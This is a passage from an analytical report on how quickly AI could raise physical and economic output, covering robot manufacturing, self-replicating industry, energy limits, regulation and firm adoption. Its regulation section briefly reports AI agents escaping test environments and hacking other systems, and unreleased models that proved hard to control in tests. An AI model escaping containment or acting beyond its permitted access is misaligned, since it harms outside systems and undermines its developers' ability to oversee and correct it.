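Denain and Rivière also estimated how long it would take to set up robot factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. They think a Chinese robot factory could take 6 to 9 months if cost didn't matter, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but an American firm could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

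Finding workers would be fairly easy. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so workers could train during construction.

Gearboxes are a tighter limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint of a robot needs a precision gearbox, called a *reducer*, that trades speed for force. A typical humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, often in the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the 2025 output, but only if no other industry uses any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that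 robots would barely affect their markets.

Tesla's plans already exceed this limit. The company designed its first Optimus line to build a million robots a year, according to the Chinese-language report *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). Musk expects output to rise slowly, because each robot has about 10,000 parts and the weakest supplier limits how fast production can grow. Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such complex hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

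Manufacturers can make more reducers, though. Reducers must be precise to micrometers, rather than nanometers like chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect ordinary expansion to quadruple supply by 2030. They think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Their final estimate for the end of 2030 is lower than the wartime comparison suggests, because building factories would take up much of 2028. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. Their central estimate for quadrupeds, which are simpler to make, is 8 to 15 million. They think drone makers could reach 100 to 200 million without hitting hard limits. Without a surge in demand, the numbers would be much smaller. IDC's *From Task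 Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids by 2030.

Even a few million robots a year would not replace many workers at first. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 7 million a year at the end of 2030, manufacturers would have built about 6 million humanoids by then. A robot running around the clock works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 6 million of them could do the work of roughly 25 million people. That is around 1% of the billions of people who do physical work.

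### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the effect of robots helping to build more robots, though they expect it to matter after the first few waves of production. Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar focus on this feedback loop in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect it to start later than the feedback loop in AI research and to run more slowly. They guess that robot technology improves twofold every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI.

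In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, watching through cameras and advising each worker in real time. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. This stage needs no robots, so it could begin quickly. But they say little about equipment. A car plant that already runs two shifts cannot make ten times as many cars with the same machines, however well AI directs the staff.

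In the next stage, robots do all the work in factories, including making more robots. The note estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year, and supports this with two calculations. The first is based on American manufacturing, which each year produces about half as much value as its equipment and buildings are worth. At that rate the equipment could copy itself in two years, or faster under skilled AI management. The second is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but the cost of building new factories quickly would stretch this to a year or two, and cheap AI labor might then halve it.

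The main text puts the robot doubling time at about a year, while the appendix ends by saying "a few years, rather than months or decades". Over five years, the number of robots would grow 32-fold if it doubled every year, but less than fourfold if it doubled every three years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles one to five times, and robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three would take a year and a half, and all later doublings combined would take another year and a half. Physical limits would stop the acceleration long before then.

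The last stage is *nanotechnology*, meaning microscopic machines that build larger things. Small objects are quicker to make. The note cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks, and concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals show that such fast reproduction is physically possible, but they don't indicate how long it would take to invent machines that do the same and can also build a power station.

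### How fast a machine economy could copy itself

Binder replaces these rough estimates with a detailed one in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses *input-output tables*, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The latest full American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each industry, find how much of every other industry's output it uses up per dollar of its own. Steelmaking, for example, uses iron ore, coal and electricity.
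2. Find how much equipment and how many buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output, and which industries make them.
3. Add what it takes each year to replace equipment that wears out.
4. Assume that human labor is unnecessary and that people consume nothing, so that all remaining output goes into new equipment.
5. Find the mix of industries that lets all of them grow at the same rate, as fast as possible.

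With only one industry, the answer would be

growth rate = (1 − inputs used up − equipment replaced) ÷ equipment needed

where every quantity is per dollar of yearly output. If the industry used up 40 cents of inputs, spent 10 cents on replacements and needed $1 of equipment, it would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to solve the problem for many industries at once.

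For the American economy the answer is 0.61 a year. This is a continuous rate, which means that growth compounds at every moment, so output rises by 84% in a year rather than 61%. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the rate, which comes to 1.1 years. Binder then adds complications one at a time. Converted from his growth rates, the doubling times in months are:

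| Each row adds to the one above | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace labor at a cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment waits 1 month and new buildings 6 months before use | 18 | 14 | 9 |
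| People consume about half of what is left for growth | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Robots add little to the doubling time because they are a small part of what the economy must produce. At maximum growth, robots account for 1.4% of output and data centers for 0.5%. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to about 20%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17%. If robots cost ten times as much as he assumes and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing power, an economy that ran its plants as they are run now would double in about 25 months instead of 15.

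He gets similar results from other rich countries' tables, so an error in the American data is less of a worry. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two estimates partly share a method. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting that they compare factories' output with the value of the factories' equipment.

### Why energy is the tightest limit

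In a fast-growing economy, the industry that takes longest to reproduce its own equipment limits how fast the rest can grow. Binder calculated this payback time for each industry, counting everything its suppliers use. With today's fuels, oil and gas extraction takes longest, at about 0.11 years, but machine tools take nearly as long, at 0.08 years. In an economy that ran on solar power, electricity generation would take 1.6 years, about 20 times as long as machine tools, because solar farms cost a lot to build and repay the investment slowly.

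An economy growing this fast could not rely on oil for long. Binder estimates that producers could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels with current methods. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel used along the way, and a fivefold expansion would take more than the recoverable supply. Gas would last through more growth and coal through much more, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. With factories running around the clock, replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. With nuclear power instead, it is about 17 months. Binder has since agreed that a reliable solar grid would need more than four hours of storage, so the doubling time with solar is probably longer than 18 months.

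Metals are less of a limit. Miners would have to work poorer copper ores, for example, but aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. The robots themselves would not use much electricity either. At about 1 kilowatt each, 10 million of them would need 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Most of the energy would go into making metals, machinery and buildings.

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot growth cannot be very fast if it relies on solar power, because factories cannot multiply faster than their panels repay the energy used to make them. Today's panels take about a year to do so. Binder answers that manufacturers now build panels to last 25 years, which would be wasteful in an economy that doubled every few months. He worked out a design for thin panels that last one year, with storage and long power lines, and found that it could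 repay its energy in about ten days. Physics allows this design, but it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so the first robot factories might not be able to use it.

Energy is the tightest of several limits. When Binder ran his model with production methods better suited to robots, the doubling time fell to about 7 months. Making energy free shortened it only to about 5.5 months, because machine tools and steel then limited growth.

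### What the fast estimates take for granted

Binder's maximum applies to an economy that robots already run. Getting there requires building the robots, the process Denain and Rivière describe, and learning to do what factory workers now do. *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future* argues that much of the knowledge needed to run an advanced factory exists only in the heads of people who have run one. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has some of the most automated factories in the world and still employs 84,000 people, more than 80% of them graduates. Input-output tables record what such a firm buys but not what its engineers know. AI could learn what they know by working alongside them, as new staff do, but only if firms let it in, and chipmakers guard their methods closely.

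The tables could also hide shortages of particular machines. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points to the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Their only maker, the Dutch firm ASML, produces about 65 a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and depends on a few specialized suppliers. Even if AI did all the engineering, somebody would still have to make the lenses and lasers. Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth for long, because they make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he says he hasn't studied the question in detail. Equipment that makes up a small share can still hold back growth when nothing else can do the same job, as with the gearboxes.

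Production could still grow a lot even if a few tasks couldn't be automated. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, which matches the lower end of Davidson's rule. But displaced workers, such as accountants, would have to learn the remaining task, and they could more plausibly learn to sort parts than to repair a lithography machine.

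Binder's results depend surprisingly little on how much people invest at the start. In a simplified version of his model, investors put a share of national income into a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13%, roughly the share Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years, because compounding makes up for the small start. But the reinvestment has to continue. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and an economy that kept doing so would grow much more slowly than one that put everything into machines. Binder expects competition between firms and between countries to keep reinvestment high, but this is a guess about politics, and his tables contain no evidence for it.

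Construction delays slow the maximum growth rate less than one might expect. With plants running around the clock, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18 if the average delay before use is two years for new buildings and six months for new equipment. Builders commit materials gradually, so an average delay of two years corresponds to projects that take four years.

Permits differ because waiting for one ties up little equipment, so a planner who foresaw the demand could apply years ahead and lose almost nothing. But firms rarely seek permission to build factories for a product that doesn't work yet. When demand first surged, they would have to wait the full time, and governments could also refuse. In his more detailed work on delays, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory waiting.

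These assumptions explain the main criticism of his series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, since he presents his result as conditional on full automation. He also dismisses a few years of slow adoption as "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable for forecasting the date of an industrial explosion, but a few years is a large error in forecasting how long takeoff lasts.

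### How long the slow phase lasts

Binder also modeled the years before the economy reaches its maximum growth rate. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools to grow that fast, so it must first use its output to change what it can make. Electricity is the slowest important industry to expand, because it is already large and needs expensive equipment. In his model, it doubles about four years after full automation and doubles again two years later. With less saving and longer construction times, the first doubling takes up to seven years.

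Binder's early figures for robots are close to those of Denain and Rivière. His model has about 20 million robots after four years if plants run around the clock. If Denain and Rivière's humanoid output grew steadily to 7 million a year by the end of 2030 and kept growing at that pace for another year, manufacturers would have built about 19 million in the four years after the surge began. The studies differ mainly in who does the work. Binder has robots and AI running everything from the first day, while Denain and Rivière have people running everything throughout. The match suggests that the supply of factories and parts matters more in those years than the supply of workers.

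The slow phase would probably last about four to seven years from the time robots could do most manual work. Firms would mostly be building factories for the first year or two. After three years, robots might do around 1% of the world's physical work, and the physical economy would double sometime between the fourth and seventh years. Each further doubling would take one to two years, even with no new technology. These estimates assume that investors respond at once and that governments let them build. Having AI direct human workers could shorten this phase, since it needs only cameras and headsets, but nobody has tested it on a large scale.

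By these estimates, physical production would change little during a capability takeoff of about three years, the median in Davidson's simulations, but would catch up fairly soon afterward. Doubling in four years means average growth of 19% a year, close to the 20% at which Davidson considers the impact takeoff complete. Doubling again in the next two years means 41% a year. These figures are for electricity rather than GDP, which includes many services that robots would affect less.

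The slow phase would last longer if AGI arrived early, because fewer robot factories would exist. If humanoid robot output keeps doubling every nine months, which is far from certain, it will grow 16-fold in three years. AGI that arrived three years earlier would therefore start with one-sixteenth of the output, and manufacturers would need about two years to make up the difference, even at the pace of a wartime surge. Robot output would then reach any given level only about one year sooner.

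## Regulation, public opposition and withheld models

Governments, voters and AI companies can hold AI back at three points. They can limit a model's *development*, for example by capping the computing power used to train it. They can block its *release*, so that the model exists but the public cannot use it. Or they can restrict its *use* in a regulated activity, such as prescribing drugs or driving taxis. Binder's model of construction delays in a robot economy leaves out the wait for official permission, because he assumed that AI eliminates it.

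A cap on training slows both the capability takeoff and the impact takeoff, because an AI has to be trained before anyone can use it. A rule about use mainly slows the impact takeoff. A ban on AI doctors, for example, doesn't stop a laboratory from making AI better at medicine. Blocking a model's release keeps it out of every workplace outside the company that trained it, but that company can still use it to develop the next model.

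### Medicine, law and taxis

Companies need government approval to sell a new drug. Part of the wait is biological, but a regulator's staff and procedures also limit how many applications it can handle. If an agency can review 100 applications a year and AI raises the number it receives from 100 to 1,000, after one year it has a backlog of 900, or nine years of work. Patients still gain something, because the agency can review the most promising drugs first. It could also use AI to read the applications, if the law allows.

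Rules and habits also affect what trials cost. The economist Eli Dourado cites a report that clinical trial costs have risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient and blames most of the increase on industry dysfunction. The higher figure cannot be typical, since the osteoporosis trials that Teslo describes cost about $50,000 to $60,000 per patient. Even that cost is enough to keep many drug candidates out of trials.

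In a licensed profession, the law controls who may do the work. American courts generally allow only licensed lawyers to represent other people, and lawyers are responsible for what they file. AI can draft a filing, but a lawyer has to check it. If checking takes a fifth of the time the whole job used to take, then by Amdahl's law each lawyer can handle at most five times as many cases. If courts required lawyers to redo the research themselves, AI would save them almost no time. The effect of licensing therefore depends on how much checking the rules require. Licensing also does little to limit the use of AI outside the regulated activity. For example, a tenant can ask a chatbot what a lease means.

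Driverless taxis show how such rules work when the technology is already in service. By September 2026, Google's sister company Waymo had opened its service to the public in 14 American cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet add up to at least 3,600 cars (relayed in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). More than half are in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the newest cities have a few dozen each. In October, Waymo expanded its coverage by nearly 250 square miles within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

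California publishes the best data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides double in about 20 months and grow tenfold in just under six years. Waymo had planned to reach more than a million paid rides a week nationwide by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*.

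About half the country permits driverless cars, but New York and Washington, D.C. still require a human operator behind the wheel, and city leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed bans (Axios, *Why Waymo could face roadblocks*, 2026). In February, New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow commercial robotaxi services outside New York City (Bloomberg Government, *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). The city's own eight-car trial ended on March 31 (Zipper, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, 2026).

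Some of the opposition comes from people whose jobs are at stake. According to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026), labor groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO helped block bills to legalize driverless cars this year by raising concerns about jobs, safety and local control. Legislation stalled in at least eight states. Congress has not settled the matter either, leaving what Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes as a patchwork of federal, state and local rules.

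New York has no driverless taxi service because of its laws, but the law doesn't fully explain the pace in California, where Waymo has permission. Rides there fell by 3% between the second and third quarters, after the company took its cars off freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, and one possible reason Hubbard gives is that the fleet grew faster than demand. In August, the state's regulator approved an expansion covering 18 counties, and Waymo said it would expand gradually. If every state legalized driverless taxis tomorrow, the company would still need years to build and place the cars. Legal delays partly overlap with other delays, so removing them would save only part of the time they take.

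### Why human steps matter more as AI improves

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in February 2025 that the better AI becomes at its part of the work, the more the remaining human part determines the result. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, Cowen (2025) writes in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, progress depends on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, rather than on how fast anyone discovers them. Cowen also names energy and employees who hate AI as bottlenecks.

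He adds that the sectors least likely to use AI well are growing as a share of the economy. Economists call this *cost disease*. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages, and schools and hospitals have to match those wages to keep their staff, even if they are no more productive themselves. Their prices rise, and they take up more of total spending. Governments run or subsidize many of these sectors. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth. Over 30 years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would be with 2% growth a year.

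Dourado reaches a similar view by looking at particular industries. Housing, energy, transportation and health care are very large, and he argues that their main obstacles are land-use rules, permits, politics and the cost of trials. He argues that American productivity has grown so slowly in the smartphone era because computers, the internet and smartphones did not remove those obstacles. He expects AI to transform media, but media makes up only about 2% of the world economy.

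How much such rules could hold back growth depends on how many tasks they reserve for people and on who is allowed to do those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review written for Epoch AI, give formulas for an economy in which only people can do some share of the tasks and AI does everything else in unlimited quantity. With an elasticity of substitution of one third, total output could rise by these multiples:

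| Share of tasks only people may do | Displaced workers can move into those tasks | Displaced workers cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 32 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 8 | 2 |

The middle column uses the same rule as Davidson's calculation. Professional licensing moves the economy toward the right-hand column, because an accountant who loses work to AI cannot start practicing surgery. Restrictions on entering a profession may therefore hold back output more than the ban on AI itself. Even so, doubling output over ten years would mean growth of about 7% a year, far above Cowen's forecast. Growth would stay near its usual rate only if rules covered more than a quarter of all tasks or AI spread slowly through the rest.

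Cowen's central point follows from the weak-link arithmetic and is hard to dispute, but we can't infer from it how long a bottleneck will last. If AI finds ten times as many good drugs, each year of delay does patients ten times as much harm, so the pressure to change the rules should grow. Dourado's examples are evidence that this pressure can fail for decades. Reforming land use and permits would already be worth a great deal, but the people who would benefit are less organized than those who object.

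### What governments can block at the end of 2026

The European Union has the clearest legal power over releases. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and it could lose far more if it were shut out of the European market.

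The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. However, some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Act can delay AI's impact in Europe but can do little about a model that a company tests and does not release.

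The United States has no comparable law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of powerful models before release but no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In practice, officials have had more influence than the order suggests. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, cites two people who said the government was choosing which organizations could use the newest models, and reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

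*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. In early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). That agreement is also nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

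Three proposals in Congress would replace these arrangements with law, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None has passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
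- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or external use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

MONITOR applies mainly to the release of models, while SAFE also covers their development and internal use. SAFE is therefore the proposal most likely to slow the capability takeoff. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start. Chan and colleagues estimate that fully automated AI research could become ten times faster in about that time. If that acceleration began when the bill passed, most of it would happen before SAFE's limits on growth took effect.

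### Models that stay inside the company

Companies also hold models back themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about the models, which have been hard to control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some want future models kept for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

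The sources are anonymous and the report does not measure the gap, but there is public evidence that it exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

A withheld model can still speed up AI research, because researchers at the company that trained it can use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By May, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

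Davidson expected AI research to be the activity where impact follows capability most closely, and withholding a model from the public leaves that research largely unaffected. The company loses revenue, but it can use the computing power that would have served customers for research instead. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, withholding each new model for a year keeps the public one order of magnitude behind the laboratory, compared with the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's effective FLOP gap.

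Mills mentions that companies could keep their strongest systems internal and offer products built on them for business, science and mathematics. That would speed up the impact in those fields while other users waited. It would not solve the safety problem, since the model would still be running inside the company. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

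### Limits on training

Capping the size of training runs would be the most direct way to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could police runs above roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for some time, because training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Courts could also interpret copyright law strictly, which would restrict the data that developers can train on.

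Better algorithms would gradually weaken such a cap. Suppose a government froze the size of the largest runs just as AI became able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Software alone would then have to close Davidson's gap of 4 orders of magnitude. That would take 29 years if algorithms doubled in efficiency every 2.2 years, as he assumed, or 5 years if they doubled every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use. Automated research could shorten these times, while a shortage of computing power for experiments could lengthen them. To keep the cap effective, the government would have to lower it repeatedly, which means monitoring ever smaller computing centers. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a human brain learns with very little energy and data, so governments might eventually need to monitor tiny amounts of computing.

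Local opposition to data centers affects the supply of compute rather than any particular model. On November 3, 2026, American voters chose the restrictive side in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Developers can build elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to raise costs and delay projects than to stop growth. They would matter more if many states adopted similar rules.

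### Regulation among nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine reasons why AI that can replace human labor might not produce *explosive growth*, which they define as world output rising by at least 30% in a year. They judged each reason separately:

| Chance that the objection blocks explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely" (10% to 33%) | Regulation; scarce inputs such as land and energy; slow automation of the hardest tasks; difficulty making AI behave as intended; growth that official statistics miss |
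| "Very unlikely" (1% to 10%) | Research that is harder than expected; people's preference for human work; the record of earlier technologies; physical limits |

Regulation is therefore among the stronger objections, though they expect it to fail. They think the potential gains would give governments strong reasons to allow AI, and that enforcement would have to be nearly worldwide and last for decades.

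If the nine objections to explosive growth were independent, these chances would imply a 9% to 57% probability that none of them succeeded. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because very capable AI would help people get around several of them at once. Overall, they estimate that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

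But they were asking whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. Regulation that delayed faster growth by only ten years would fail that test, and they accept that regulation may delay AI's impact. Ten years is more than three times as long as Davidson's median takeoff. Their review is therefore evidence against a permanent block on growth, but it is little evidence against a delay long enough to separate the impact takeoff from the capability takeoff.

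### Whether competition wears restraint down

People usually reply that competition will remove these obstacles, because a country that restricts AI falls behind countries that don't, and a company that holds back loses customers to its rivals. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said companies keep building systems they cannot reliably control partly because they face commercial pressure and fear that "less responsible" competitors will get ahead.

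Recent events partly support this. Early in 2026, Anthropic held out against the Defense Department on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). About two weeks after that report, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)), though it kept the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Competition therefore shortened the delay but didn't remove every restriction.

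Erdil and Besiroglu's longest example is England's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to itself. The country banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans as futile. The case shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from rivals. It is weaker evidence about rules on using a technology, because England never tried to stop its own factories from running the machines.

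Nuclear power is the best-known case of restraint that lasted. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, even though neighboring France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Regulation was not the only cause, since high construction costs and cheap gas also held the industry back in many countries. Giving up nuclear power was also relatively easy, because countries could burn gas or build wind farms instead. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons, where agreements have been imperfect, because it offers much larger economic gains than nuclear power and a possible military advantage.

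Even imperfect agreements can greatly slow the spread of a technology. Eighty years after the first nuclear bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But enriching uranium still takes large facilities, while the cost of training an AI of a given ability keeps falling. Arms control is therefore a better guide to the first few years of AI restrictions than to later decades.

These cases suggest that competition weakens a rule most when rivals can take business or power from the place that imposes it. New York loses little to Texas by requiring human taxi drivers, because Texan robotaxis cannot serve passengers in Manhattan. The same is true of courts and hospitals, where local customers have few alternatives and local professions have strong influence over the rules. Some economists estimate that letting people move freely between countries could roughly double world output, yet governments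 have controlled their borders for generations. A rule that made a country's army or exports uncompetitive would face much more pressure to change.

Companies may also hold back out of self-interest. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI is so unsafe that using it harms its owner, the owner has reason to slow down even without an agreement with rivals. A developer whose model might hack outside companies could face lawsuits and government action, so it has reason to withhold the model even if a rival releases something similar. It has less reason to keep the model out of its own research, where it gains the most and outsiders see the least. Competition is therefore more likely to keep companies training and using powerful models internally than to bring those models quickly into courtrooms, hospitals and taxis.

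## How quickly firms and workers adopt AI

Most office work needs no license, and anyone with an internet connection can try a new AI model within minutes of its release. So if AI is slow to change an ordinary accounting department, the organization itself must be the main cause. Davidson's guess of about ten years for AI's economic impact rested partly on how slowly earlier technologies had spread. The history of those technologies and the surveys of 2026 give some idea of what causes the delay.

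### From a capable model to changed output

For an insurance company that wants AI to settle claims for damaged cars, *access* is the easy part of adoption. The company can buy a subscription in a day, although its lawyers may take months to approve sending customers' data to an outside supplier.

The company then has to learn how far it can trust the system. If a claim takes ten steps and the AI gets each step right 98% of the time, about 18% of claims will contain at least one mistake. The company can cope if the AI flags the claims it is unsure about, but not if the bad decisions look like the good ones. Researchers including Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor want developers to measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

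*Integration* means connecting the AI to the company's records and software. The policies may be in one system, the photographs in another and the payments in a third, and each needs its own connection and permissions. Experienced staff also know some things that aren't recorded in any of these systems, such as which garages inflate their bills.

Even an AI that a company trusts and has connected to its systems may change little unless the company redesigns the work. If the AI assesses an insurance claim in one minute, the customer still waits four days if a supervisor takes that long to sign the file. The company could let the AI pay small claims at once and send only large or suspicious ones to people, but that would change several people's jobs.

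Finally, someone has to manage the new arrangement by choosing how many decisions to check, who answers for mistakes and what the displaced staff should do. Firms differ greatly in how well they do this. A Brookings (2026) briefing on the spread of AI cites British data in which the best-managed tenth of firms were far more likely to adopt advanced technologies than the worst-managed tenth. Better-managed firms were also more likely to carry out their adoption plans.

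### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Redesigning American factories for electricity took decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the economic historian Paul David's account of that change. In his account, electric motors barely affected measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

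A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in a production line. This meant changing the buildings and finding new ways to organize and control the work, which took experiments across many industries. Workers gained more autonomy, so owners had to hire and train them differently.

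Some of that delay will not recur, because a company can install software without rebuilding its offices. But companies will still have to experiment, since nobody yet knows the best way to run an insurance company with AI.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a general explanation for such delays, the *productivity J-curve*. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to invest in training, better records and new procedures. Paying staff to produce these things adds to the firm's measured costs, but statisticians mostly do not count them as output.

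Take a firm whose 100 workers produce $10 million a year. For two years, ten of them work on redesigning its operations. Everyone then returns to ordinary work and is 15% more productive than before:

| | Output that statisticians count | Value of the redesign work, which they do not count | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million a year | none | $100,000 |
| During the two-year redesign | $9 million a year | $1 million a year | $90,000 |
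| Afterward | $11.5 million a year | none | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, tracing a rough J on a graph, although the real improvement is 15%. The redesign costs $2 million in lost output and pays for itself in 16 months, but it looks like a failure in the statistics for two years.

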